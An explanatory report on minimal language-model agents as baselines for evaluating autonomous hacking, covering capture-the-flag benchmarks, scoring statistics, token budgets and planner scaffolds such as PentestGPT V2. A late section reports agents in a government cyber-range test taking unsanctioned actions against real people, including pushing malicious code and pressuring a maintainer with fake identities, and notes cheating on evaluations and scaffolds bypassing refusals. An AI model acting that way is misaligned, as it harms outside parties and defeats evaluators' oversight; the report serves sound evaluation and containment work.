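# Minimal language-model agents as a baseline for measuring autonomous hacking ability

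## Hacking tasks, language models and the software that connects them

A minimal language-model agent is a language model inside a small program that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and continue until it finishes or runs out of budget. Evaluators often start with one to measure how well a model can hack without human help, then compare larger systems against it. The larger systems add planners, memory stores, search procedures or several cooperating agents, and their builders usually report higher scores. Whether those higher scores can be attributed to the additions depends on details of how the tests work.

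### Why a model needs a scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Asked how to break into a test server, it can describe a plausible method or write a program that might work, but it cannot run anything on the server by itself. An evaluator could grade the description, and some benchmarks quiz models on security knowledge. These tests leave out most of hacking, which involves trying something, reading the error message and using it to choose the next attempt. A model that has to write its whole answer in advance cannot find out, for example, that a file it relied on does not exist.

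*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) measured how much feedback helps models on ordinary programming tasks. Models got either a single try at a database query or up to ten turns in which software ran each query and returned the output. GPT-4's success rate rose from 9.1% to 73.7%. Part of that gain comes from the rules, since the ten-turn runs continued until the answer was right, so the model in effect got a prompt to try again. GPT-4 gained less on shell commands, going from 34.0% to 48.5%. All seven models did better with feedback on both sets of tasks.

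The software that provides this feedback is the scaffold. It builds the model's prompts, runs the actions that the model writes, and returns the results. The model and its scaffold together form the agent, which is what an evaluator tests. Outside the agent, a second program called the evaluation runner starts the target, enforces the budget and scores the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction but uses the names "agent harness" and "evaluation harness". Other writers use "harness" for both, so readers can easily mistake a change to one for a change to the other.

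In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) describe a runner that starts a vulnerable web application in a container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) and plants a fresh secret string inside. It then gives the agent the application's address, stops the run at a fixed dollar limit, and marks the task as solved only if the transcript contains the secret. This setup doesn't help the agent hack, but mistakes in it can change the score. About 40 of the 104 applications needed repairs before the full set would run, and without them, failures caused by broken applications could have been blamed on the model. Anthropic similarly warns that when a capable model fails a task on every one of many tries, the task is usually faulty.

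So a score from such a test depends on at least the model, the scaffold and the runner. Two groups can report different scores for the same model even if neither made an error.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which began as contests for people. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces them to the DEF CON hacking conference in 1993. In language-model benchmarks, the solver receives a short description and sometimes files or the address of a running server. The solver must then find and exploit a weakness to reach a string hidden in the system, called the flag. The usual categories are cryptography, forensics, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), exploiting flaws in compiled programs, and a miscellaneous category.

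Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, describe a task in which the agent must get past a login page that demands a one-time password. The agent receives the page's source code, which contains a dummy flag, and the address of a live copy that holds the real flag. Reading the code can reveal the weakness, but only a successful attack on the live copy yields the real flag. The runner compares the submitted string with the stored flag and records 1 or 0. Scoring this way takes little effort and leaves little room for argument, and an agent cannot earn credit for a convincing account of a failed attack.

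An agent scores 0 whether it makes no progress or fails on the last step. Zhang and colleagues therefore also split each task into questions that lead up to the flag, such as which file contains the weakness. In this mode, an agent that answers four of five questions correctly scores 0.8. However, the questions also act as hints, so scores with and without them do not measure the same thing.

Four CTF benchmarks recur in the studies of scaffolds:

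- InterCode-CTF, which Yang and colleagues built, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students.
- NYU CTF Bench, from Shao and colleagues, has 200 tasks from the student competitions of New York University's annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week.
- Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, and the first human team to solve each one needed anywhere from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.
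- The XBOW set has 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, covering 26 categories of weakness, each in its own container.

A CTF task typically exercises one skill on one small target. Real intrusions run longer, and an attacker who gets into one machine uses it to reach the next. Cyber ranges reproduce these conditions more closely. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards institute NIST, describes them as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Organisations built them to train staff and to test products safely. An evaluator can put an agent in one, give it an objective deep in the network and measure how far it gets.

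The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. The institute reports the average number of steps a model completes and how many attempts out of ten reach the end. Unlike a flag, the step count gives credit for partial progress. But nobody has shown that the steps are equally hard, so completing 16 of them may not be half the work, and one difficult step can hold several models at the same score. A range is also a single scenario, so running it ten times shows how reliably an agent handles that network but not much about how it would handle another.

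### Tokens, turns and budgets

A model reads and writes text in tokens, short chunks that are often a common word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. A turn is one pass through the loop, in which the model writes an action and the scaffold runs it, then adds the output to the history that the model reads on the next turn.

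A simple scaffold resends the whole history at every turn, so token use grows much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call involves about 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together use about 5 million, although the run produced only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. Long runs also fill the context window. One remedy is context compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. The main experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) trigger compaction at 130,000 tokens, and the smallest context window among the models tested is 200,000.

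Evaluators limit each run with a budget, set in turns, tokens, dollars or hours. These limits do not convert neatly into each other. A dollar cap allows fewer turns with a more expensive model, and a turn cap does not limit how much the model writes in each turn.

Token limits also vary widely. In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 turns per task, each with at most 6,000 input tokens and, for nearly all of their models, 2,000 output tokens, for a total of 120,000. The CTF runs that McFadyen and colleagues analyse had a cap of 50 million, roughly 400 times as much, and the runs on The Last Ones had 100 million. A failure under the smaller limit may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a curve of success against tokens used instead of a single score at a fixed limit.

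The budget also includes the rules for submitting answers. In Cybench, a submitted answer ends the attempt, so an agent that guesses too early fails the task. In the CTF runs that McFadyen and colleagues use, the model learns whether it has succeeded and can keep working if it has not, so a premature guess uses only a few more tokens.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same agent can solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, each from a clean start. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k independent attempts.

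For a single task the arithmetic is short. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent has a probability p = 0.3 of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k = 5 attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. The chance that all five attempts succeed is 0.3^5, or about 0.002. The same agent can therefore look strong or hopeless depending on which of these the evaluator reports. The chance of at least one success may be the better guide when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the agent's ability when a failed attempt raises an alarm.

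The formula applies to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives the wrong answer. If an agent always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other, its average success rate is 0.5, and the formula would predict a pass@5 of 0.97. The true pass@5 is 0.5, because retrying doesn't help with the second task. The gain from retries depends on how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time.

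A pass@5 score for one system therefore cannot be compared with a single-attempt score for another. Five fresh attempts also differ from one long run with five submissions, because in the long run the agent keeps what it learned from earlier mistakes, along with any false ideas it picked up.

### When is one agent better than another?

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same set of tasks once. A alone solves 8 tasks and B alone solves 2, so A solves 6 more in total. Only these 10 tasks help to distinguish the agents, because both agents solved or both failed each of the others.

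The exact McNemar test treats these ten tasks as coin flips. If the agents were equally good, each task would be as likely to be solved by A as by B, and the chance of A solving 8 or more would be 56 in 1,024, or about 0.055. The two-sided test doubles this to about 0.11, or one in nine, because a gap at least this large could also have favored B. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only when this probability is below 0.05. The agents may still differ in ability, but ten disagreements are too few to show a difference.

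The totals alone are not enough to run the test. A lead of six tasks gives a p-value of about 0.03 if the split is 6 to 0, but about 0.33 if it is 16 to 10. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two totals, which is a good reason to publish results task by task.

Many published differences between scaffolds are this small or smaller. When Zhang and colleagues ran four scaffolds with the same model on Cybench's 40 tasks without the guiding questions, the best and the worst were never more than three tasks, or 7.5 percentage points, apart. Even if the better scaffold had solved every task the worse one solved plus three more, the p-value would be 0.25. Results also vary by chance between runs of an unchanged agent. When Dhakal and colleagues ran one agent twice on the XBOW set, it solved 22 of the 104 tasks in only one of the two runs.

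### The attribution question

The cause of a difference in scores can be unclear even when the difference is large and repeatable. New penetration-testing systems (software that attacks a target with permission, to find its weaknesses) often combine a new scaffold with a newer model. Dhakal and colleagues point out that the tools, the budget and even the selection of tasks can also change. A higher score could then come from the new planner or memory store, as the builders claim, but it could equally come from the newer model, which would have improved the score as much in a plain loop.

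Surveys of published systems have the same problem. Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, rated 21 works on security agents and benchmarks for abilities such as planning, memory and tool use, and found that the top performers had above-average ratings for planning and reasoning. This correlation is across papers with different benchmarks, and it does not hold the model fixed. Strong planning may have produced the high scores, or the teams that built planners may also have had better models. Khurana and Jain themselves complain that outcome scores reduce many design choices to a single number.

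When a new system scores higher than an old one, the improvement may come from the model, the scaffold or the budget. To tell which, an evaluator has to hold some of these fixed while changing another.

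## What a minimal agent contains and why evaluators use one

A scaffold with few parts is easier to hold fixed. A minimal agent has one loop, a shell or code tool, a running history and a rule for stopping. The details of the loop still differ between minimal agents in ways that change scores.

### The loop, step by step

For capture-the-flag tasks, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
history = [task prompt]

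repeat until the turn limit or token budget runs out:
    reply  = call the model with the whole history
    action = look for an action in the reply

    if there is no readable action:
        result = an error message
    else if the action submits a flag:
        if the flag is correct: stop, task solved
        result = "incorrect"
    else:
        output = run the action in the sandbox
        result = output, shortened if too long

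    add reply and result to history

stop, task not solved
```

The task prompt describes the target, lists the available tools and sets a format for actions. If the model writes only commentary or formats its command incorrectly, the scaffold returns an error message and the model uses up a turn.

Commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. An agent that can execute arbitrary code could otherwise put critical systems at risk, according to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A single command can print thousands of lines, so scaffolds usually cut long output before adding it to the history. They also add the model's own replies, because the model retains nothing between calls and would otherwise see results without the commands that produced them.

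In an invented beginner task, a flag is hidden in a single text file. On the first turn, the model runs a shell command that lists the files and prints the one it finds. The output is `c3ludHt1cnl5Yl9qYmV5cX0=`. The mix of letters and digits ending in an equals sign suggests Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, so the model runs a decoder on the second turn. This gives `synt{uryyb_jbeyq}`, which has the format of a flag but the wrong letters. On the third turn, the model writes a line of Python that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the output is `flag{hello_world}`. The model submits this string on the fourth turn, and the runner confirms that it matches and ends the run.

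This scaffold contains nothing about encodings. It only returned the half-decoded text, from which the model could infer that another step was needed.

A model can also plan inside such a loop. In ReAct, the most common version, the model writes a thought before each action, which might be a plan for the next ten turns, and reads the observation before writing the next thought. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into eight stages, including planning and reflection, and notes that simple tool-calling agents skip those two. Their software does skip them, but the model may still plan and reflect in its own text. The agent remains minimal because no separate part of the scaffold stores the plan, checks it or makes the model follow it.

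### Choices inside a small loop

Two agents can both fit the pseudocode and still score differently, since almost every line leaves something to decide.

One choice is how the model states its action. Gulati (2025) read the code of mini-SWE-agent, a very small programming agent, and reports in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that its only tool was bash, a standard Linux shell, and that it extracted commands from the model's ordinary text. Many other scaffolds use function calling, in which the model returns each action as structured data. With either method, a model that chooses the right command but formats it badly loses a turn, so a low score may partly reflect formatting errors. Yang and colleagues record the share of actions that their environment cannot parse or execute, so readers can check for this.

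Output limits also affect an agent's performance. The Pragmatic Engineer's *ai coding agents* reports that SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time because the agent did worse when it saw more. It also reports that models have trouble interpreting an empty result after a command succeeds. Neither problem is related to hacking skill. But if a scaffold keeps only the first 100 lines of an output and the useful error message is on line 3,000, the model has to notice that part of the output is missing and search for it.

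The pseudocode does not show which programs the sandbox contains. For most of its CTF tasks in 2024, AISI gave models a Python interpreter, a shell and the ability to edit files. For harder tasks, it used a different scaffold that added specialised CTF software similar to what human contestants would have. An agent with internet access may be able to install a missing program, but without access, a task may be impossible if the sandbox lacks the necessary tools.

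Limits on turns and money vary just as much. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) describes one agent capped at 100 turns and $10 per run, and another capped at 300 turns. A paper that describes its agent only as "a ReAct agent" omits most of what another team would need to repeat the test.

### Four versions of the loop

Yang and colleagues tested two loops in InterCode. "Try Again", which produced the ten-turn results described earlier, ends when the answer is correct or the turns run out. Their version of ReAct adds written thoughts and lets the model decide when it has finished.

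AISI's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, supports another ReAct-style loop. McFadyen and colleagues used it to run six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Models got shell and Python tools on the benchmarks that needed them, and could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, the software reported whether each answer was correct, while in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A second language model compared the submissions and ended the run if three in a row meant the same thing.

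| Loop | What the model writes on a turn | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| "Try Again" in InterCode | Code to run | A correct result or the turn limit |
| ReAct in InterCode | A thought, then code to run | The model's decision to stop |
| ReAct-style agent in Inspect | A tool call or an answer | The token budget, repeated answers or, with feedback, a correct answer |
| mini-SWE-agent | Text containing a shell command | The model's signal that it has finished |

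The stopping rule, shown in the last column, strongly affects what the score means. "Try Again" uses information from the scorer, so the model never has to recognise a correct answer. A model that decides for itself when to stop can solve most of a task and then give up, or confidently submit a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues chose the rule for "Try Again" to show how well models correct errors, and the rule for ReAct to show how well a general strategy works. Because the rules differ, a gap between the two scores in InterCode could come from ReAct's written thoughts or from the stopping rule.

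In CTF tasks, telling the agent when it is right has some justification, because a real contestant who submits a flag learns at once whether it was correct. An attacker on a real network often gets no such message, although the result may be obvious if, for example, a stolen password works.

### How small is minimal?

For mini-SWE-agent, "minimal" refers to the amount of code. PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, the package-index page for version 1, gives 100 lines of Python for the agent and another 100 for the environment, the model connection and the run script. The version 2 page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, gives about the same figure for the agent itself.

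Other researchers use "minimal" for programs with more parts. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, call their 630-line penetration-testing agent minimal, and count between 1,822 and 9,100 lines in the core code of three other systems. But Cochise has a separate executor, a store of findings and a planner that maintains a list of tasks, so it is the kind of planner system that a one-loop baseline should help to test.

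Line counts are unreliable even as a measure of length. The smallest of the three other systems, PentestGPT, runs on top of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, which Happe and Cito leave out of the count. For the CAI framework, they count 9,100 core lines and 41,183 lines in total. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who also include CAI in their comparison, report 293,000 to 600,000 lines for each of the agents they compare with their smallest one. The two teams may have looked at different versions, but they probably also disagreed about which supporting code to count.

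That smallest agent, GCAI, has five tools, a step that compresses the history and a persistent record of tasks, all in 1,344 lines. Though small, it is tuned to CTF tasks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the scaffold, and their software kept a rewrite only if it scored higher on a set of Cybench training tasks, with 70% of the score coming from the solve rate. Some of the rewrites focused on patterns specific to CTF tasks and on detecting flags.

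Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are plain coding agents, made for general programming rather than hacking. They contain far more code than a one-loop agent, and they can keep to-do lists and summarise long histories. Whether they count as simple depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Comparing a specialised hacking system with a one-loop agent shows whether added structure of any kind helps, while comparing it with a plain coding agent shows whether it does better than something anyone can already download. A specialised system could beat the one-loop agent because it summarises its history, yet fail to beat Claude Code, which does that too.

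### The cost of resending the history

In the beginner task above, the model had read the task prompt four times and the contents of the file three times by its last call. This rereading hardly matters over four turns, but it becomes the largest cost in a run with many turns.

Suppose that the prompt has s tokens and that each turn adds d tokens, counting both the model's reply and the result. The first call reads s tokens, the second reads s + d, and call number k reads s + (k − 1)d. Adding up n calls gives

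tokens read = ns + dn(n − 1)/2.

With s = d = 1,000 and n = 100, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 4,950,000, for the total of about 5 million mentioned earlier. Doubling the run to 200 turns roughly quadruples the total, to 20.1 million, because the second term grows with the square of n.

The 200th call also reads 200,000 tokens, which would fill the smallest context window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. Unless it could shorten its history, this agent would have to stop there, after using about 20 million tokens. A larger budget, such as the 50 million tokens their study allowed for CTF runs, would have no effect.

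Context compaction reduces the number of tokens the model reads. Suppose the scaffold replaces the older history with a 1,000-token summary after every 20 turns. The model reads 210,000 tokens in the first 20 turns and 230,000 in each later set of 20, which starts from the prompt and a summary. Over 100 turns, that comes to about 1.13 million tokens, plus about 90,000 for the calls that write the summaries. The total is about a quarter of the 5 million tokens read without compaction, and it grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of their square.

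Summarizing brings these savings but may leave out a password or a failed attempt that matters later. A memory component reduces this risk by storing findings separately, where the agent can look them up. Happe and Cito shorten the history in another way, by starting the executor afresh for each subtask and passing only a summary back to the planner.

A memory component can raise an agent's score without improving any of the model's decisions. It shortens the history, so a fixed token budget allows more turns and therefore more chances to succeed. To find out whether the memory itself helped, an evaluator would also have to run the plain loop with enough tokens for the same number of turns.

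In real runs, input tokens far outnumber output tokens. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Claude Code used 1.01 billion input tokens and 14.6 million output tokens over 33 tasks, a ratio of about 69 to 1. The ratio for GCAI was about 29 to 1. These ratios fit the formula, though long command outputs would also raise them. The cost may grow more slowly than the token count, because model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed.

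### Why start with a minimal agent?

Evaluators use a minimal agent mainly to separate the model's contribution from that of the components added around it. If an agent with a planner solves 30 of 40 tasks, and the same model solves 27 in a minimal loop with the same tools and budget, the planner appears to add three tasks. Happe and Cito offer Cochise for such comparisons, as a stable reference that others can modify one part at a time.

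A shared simple scaffold also makes it easier to compare models. SWE-bench's maintainers originally wanted their benchmark of real software bugs to compare language models, but the top of the leaderboard filled with very different scaffolds, from simple loops to systems that retrieved documents or generated several solutions and reviewed them. The maintainers therefore added a "Bash Only" leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so developers cannot rank higher by building a better scaffold.

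The mini-SWE-agent project gives a rough sense of how much an agent's success rate can change while its loop stays small. The project's page for version 1 reports a 65% success rate on GitHub issues, and the page for version 2 reports more than 74%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro among the models. The developers revised the software between versions, so newer models may not account for the whole rise.

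Using one scaffold for every model still favours some of them, because developers train models on particular tool formats. McFadyen and colleagues, who also use one scaffold for all their models, caution that a comparable set-up may not bring out everything a model can do.

Small scaffolds are also easier to reproduce. A researcher can read 630 lines in an afternoon and check what each one does. Commercial coding agents change often and come with features an evaluator may not want. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to pin Claude Code to one version, patch it to stop sending usage data, and route its requests through their own software. Anyone repeating the test would need to do the same.

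Finally, success at a task in a simple loop with only a shell gives a lower bound on the model's ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues. The same paper cautions that success in one setting may not carry over to another. The bound also holds only if the agent solved the task in the intended way. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues guard against one form of cheating by removing stray copies of the flag from the target before each run, because an agent that finds one can score without showing that it can exploit the weakness.

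A minimal agent's score is a lower bound on what the model could do with the best available scaffold. A larger scaffold can still score lower than the minimal agent, for example if its planner uses up tokens or commits the agent to a bad plan.

### The risk of underestimating an attacker

The main objection to using a minimal agent is that a determined attacker would improve on it by writing better prompts, adding specialised tools, spending more and adjusting the scaffold until it works. If a government or an AI company treats the minimal agent's score as the model's limit, it may conclude that a model is safe to release when it is not.

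Happe and Cito, for example, tried mini-SWE-agent on the simulated Windows network they use to test Cochise. The agent managed the initial exploitation but not a multi-stage compromise. They note that it has no means of managing a long run, and caution that they tested one model in one scaffold at one point in time. An evaluator who saw only that trial might still conclude that the model could not carry out a long attack. McFadyen and colleagues similarly note that turn caps, timeouts and poor handling of the history can all create an apparent ceiling that has nothing to do with the model.

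One reply is that a weak test can be good enough while models are far from dangerous. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts easier tests and weak elicitation provided developers are doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. It is hard to know when that time has come, because an evaluator who sees only the weak score has to guess how much a stronger set-up would add, and that amount may change with each new model. Evaluators therefore need to check the safety margin occasionally with a serious attempt at elicitation.

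It is also unclear how much effort most attackers would put in. Happe and Cito expect malicious users to rely mostly on existing tools instead of building their own. If they are right, a plain coding agent may be a better stand-in for a typical attacker than either a 100-line loop or an elaborate research system. A well-funded group could do much more, so the minimal agent's score is only a starting point for estimating what such a group could achieve.

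These uses call for separate measurements. The minimal agent is a baseline for measuring what an addition contributes. Estimating the worst plausible misuse requires the best scaffold and the largest budget the evaluator can manage. Running both setups on the same tasks would also show how far the minimal agent falls short of the stronger one.

### Does the ability come from the model or the scaffold?

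Researchers disagree about where hacking agents get their offensive ability. Shahriar and colleagues, who surveyed 274 papers on AI agents and security, write that for many agents it comes from the scaffold, while Happe and Cito write that Cochise gets it from the underlying language models.

The survey bases its argument on refusals. A base model will often refuse a hacking task when asked directly but carry it out inside an agent. The scaffold changed whether the model complied, but this does not show that it supplied the skill, because the model may have had the ability in both settings. The change in compliance matters a great deal for misuse, and refusals can also distort evaluations because they score the same as failures. AISI runs some of its tests with the developers' misuse filters switched off so that it can measure ability separately from such safeguards.

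Shahriar and colleagues are right that a model needs some scaffold, but a 100-line loop is enough. Their claim provides little evidence about whether a planner or a team of agents would add more.

Even a short program can make a large difference, so a minimal harness doesn't show that the ability must come from the model. Happe and Cito make that inference when they discuss whether it is ethical to release Cochise. Cochise has a planner, and their own trial suggests that the simpler mini-SWE-agent got less far on the same network. Their main evaluation changes the model and keeps the harness fixed, so it cannot show how much the planner contributes.

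There may be no single way to divide credit for a score between the model and the scaffold, because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose that a weaker model solves 10 of 40 tasks in a plain loop and 20 with a planner, while a stronger model solves 30 and 32. The planner adds 10 tasks to the weaker model's score but only two to the stronger one's. Switching to the stronger model adds 20 tasks in the plain loop but 12 with the planner. Someone who tested only the weaker model would therefore give the scaffold much more credit than someone who tested only the stronger one.

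Happe and Cito expect something like this pattern. They note that researchers have been replacing complex early scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved, and that earlier work found that added structure helped smaller models. If this trend continues, a planner that helped in 2024 may be unnecessary for a model released in 2026. An evaluator can test this by running each model in each scaffold with the same tasks and budget.

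### What the runner has to supply

Even the simplest loop lets a language model run commands it chooses, so the surrounding software has to confine the agent and record what it does.

Happe and Cito put Cochise on one machine and run its commands on another, so the agent can damage the second machine but cannot change its own code or delete its logs. Only the first machine needs an internet connection to reach the model, so the target network can stay offline. The logs record each prompt, reply, command and result, along with the number of tokens and the part of the agent that made each model call. A researcher can use them to work out how much of the budget went to planning and how much to recovering from errors.

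This isolation does little good if the evaluator deliberately connects the sandbox to the internet. AISI did this when it evaluated seven models on two cyber ranges, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. No agent broke out of the sandbox, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

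In response, AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and it is building finer network controls into the cyber ranges. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published a further update on these changes and the remaining work.

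Anthropic built a classifier that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. In the pseudocode above, this check would come just before the sandbox step. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies recommended single-use infrastructure, minimal access rights and a monitored gateway that allows connections only to approved addresses, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

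These controls can also lower a model's score, even if the agent's loop stays the same. An agent without internet access is limited to the tools in its sandbox, and a monitor may end a run that could otherwise have succeeded.

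## Scaffolds with planning, memory or several agents, and their authors' tests

During a long run in a plain loop, the model may lose track of a password it found fifty turns earlier, or keep pursuing an attack that has stopped making progress. A few more turns will not fix these failures. Larger scaffolds add planners, memory stores and extra agents meant to prevent them.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, sorted failed attempts by cause. Two researchers read 200 records, 40 from each of five published systems. In 42% of the records, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or mishandled a command or its output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but lost information it had already found (18%), committed to one path too early (16%), never decided when to stop exploring and attack (12%), or completed single stages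 without linking them (12%).

The proportion of failures that better tools can fix depends on the length of the task. The XBOW web applications mostly need one to three steps, and better tools resolved 68% of the failures there. On GOAD, a simulated Windows network with five target machines, an attack takes five to ten steps, and 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agent had.

All five systems already used a task tree, fixed phases or several cooperating agents, so these designs had not eliminated the failures that planning is supposed to prevent. But the count does not show how much worse a plain loop would have done.

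### Task trees and tree search

The earliest of the five, *PentestGPT* (2023), gives the model a written outline of the whole job, called a "pentesting task tree", with notes attached to each node. The root might be the target machine, with branches for its web server and file server, each listing the tasks done and still to do. After every result, the model updates the tree, lists possible next tasks and recommends the one it judges most likely to succeed. The tree keeps old findings in the context after the original output has dropped out, but the model has to read and revise the tree as well as choose actions.

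With GPT-4, PentestGPT solved 6 of 7 easy targets and 2 of 4 medium ones, according to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025). With GPT-3.5, it solved two easy targets. The GPT-4 version did better than the models did when asked directly, but every version struggled with hard targets.

These results are now dated, and they do not measure autonomous hacking, because PentestGPT suggested steps for a person to carry out. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an automated version that kept the original prompts. It failed to take control of any of 230 simulated hosts with any of four models. In more than half of the attempts, it wrote commands containing a placeholder for the target's address, which a person would have filled in.

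PentestGPT V2, which Deng and Liu built with a partly new team, hands the tree to ordinary code, so that the model can no longer garble it. Each node records an observation, an untested hypothesis or an action with its outcome. The software also scores how difficult each branch looks:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, rescaled from 0 to 1 across the active branches. E is the average strength of the evidence along the branch, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for a login that works. C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the branch's success rate so far. Above 0.6 the agent gathers more information, below 0.3 it attacks, and in between the model chooses which to do.

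A hypothetical branch that rests on a guess and looks long might have H = 0.8, E = 0.3, C = 0.5 and S = 0.2. Its difficulty is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.71, so the agent keeps exploring. If the agent then finds a working password, the values might become H = 0.2, E = 0.9, C = 0.5 and S = 0.6, which lowers the difficulty to 0.27, so the agent attacks.

Rescaling H matters because the model's raw estimates are poor. In a pilot with 50 records, they were off by 4.2 steps on average, but the model ranked the branches fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71).

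To choose which branch to work on, the software adds three terms:

priority = promise + √2 · √(ln N / n) − 0.5 · difficulty.

Promise is a running estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the branch leads to a successful attack. N is the number of actions so far and n is the number taken on this branch, so the middle term favours branches that have had few actions. After 20 actions, this term is 0.77 for a branch that has had ten of them and 1.73 for one that has had two. That difference of 0.96 outweighs almost any difference in promise, and the difficulty penalty can never exceed 0.5. Early in a run, the formula mostly makes the agent spread its actions across branches.

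The software abandons a branch if its difficulty stays above 0.8 after at least three attempts. In the published numbers, the weakest evidence still scores 0.3, so the three terms other than context use add up to at most 0.71. A branch's difficulty can therefore exceed 0.8 only if accumulated text fills more than 45% of the context.

On 13 practice machines, V2 explored 7.8 branches on average, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and changed direction after 5.1 steps instead of 12.4. On one machine, PentestGPT failed 47 times to crack a password, while V2 moved on and found a flaw in the login check. V2's documentation search supplied the fact that exposed the flaw, so the tree alone does not explain the success. A high difficulty score can also mean either that a branch is hard or that it leads nowhere. On another machine, V2 dropped the correct branch after three failures because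 it had no documentation for an unusual protocol.

Besides the tree, V2 has a tool layer and a memory store. The tool layer gives the model structured access to 38 security programs and retrieves documentation. The memory store keeps hosts, services, passwords, open sessions and known weaknesses. The software builds each prompt from the current branch, the relevant facts and short summaries of neighbouring branches.

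Deng and colleagues compared V2 with four older systems on the same models, and separately built V2 up from a raw shell one component at a time. With GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, the results were:

| Scaffold | XBOW applications solved (%) | Practice machines fully controlled (of 13) | GOAD machines compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPT | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| PentestGPT | 53 | 8 | 1 |
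| Raw shell loop | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| VulnBot | 56 | 9 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 61 | 9 | 2 |
| Raw shell + tool layer | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| The same + tree search | 77 | 11 | 3 |
| The same + memory (full V2) | 85 | 12 | 4 |

On the XBOW set, the raw shell loop, which drops old turns as the context fills, scores higher than two of the four specialised systems and lower than the other two. On this evidence, most of the older scaffolds add little or nothing for a model from late 2025, whereas V2 adds 31 points.

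The effects of V2's components are harder to separate because Deng and colleagues always added them in the same order. The 8 points credited to memory are what it added to an agent that already had the tools and the tree, and what it would have added to the raw shell is unknown. Memory might also have added less if the shell loop had summarised old turns instead of dropping them.

The table also doesn't show the separate effects of the tree and the difficulty estimate, because both were added in one step. The closest test is a tuning experiment with GPT-4o on 30 earlier records. Removing the difficulty penalty from the priority formula lowered subtask completion from 73.8% to 68.4%. Deng and colleagues chose the size of the penalty using the same records, so this difference probably overstates the penalty's benefit. The result is weak evidence for their claim that difficulty-aware planning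 adds something that better models cannot.

The paper also does not set a common budget. On the XBOW set, V2 made a median of 12 model calls per task, fewer than the older systems' average of 15.6, so extra calls do not explain its lead over them. On GOAD, it made 18% more calls. The headline 49% is the relative improvement of V2's best score, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5, over PentestAgent's 61% with GPT-5.2. PentestAgent scored 60% with Opus 4.5, so V2's lead is slightly larger when both use the same model.

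### Planner and executor agents

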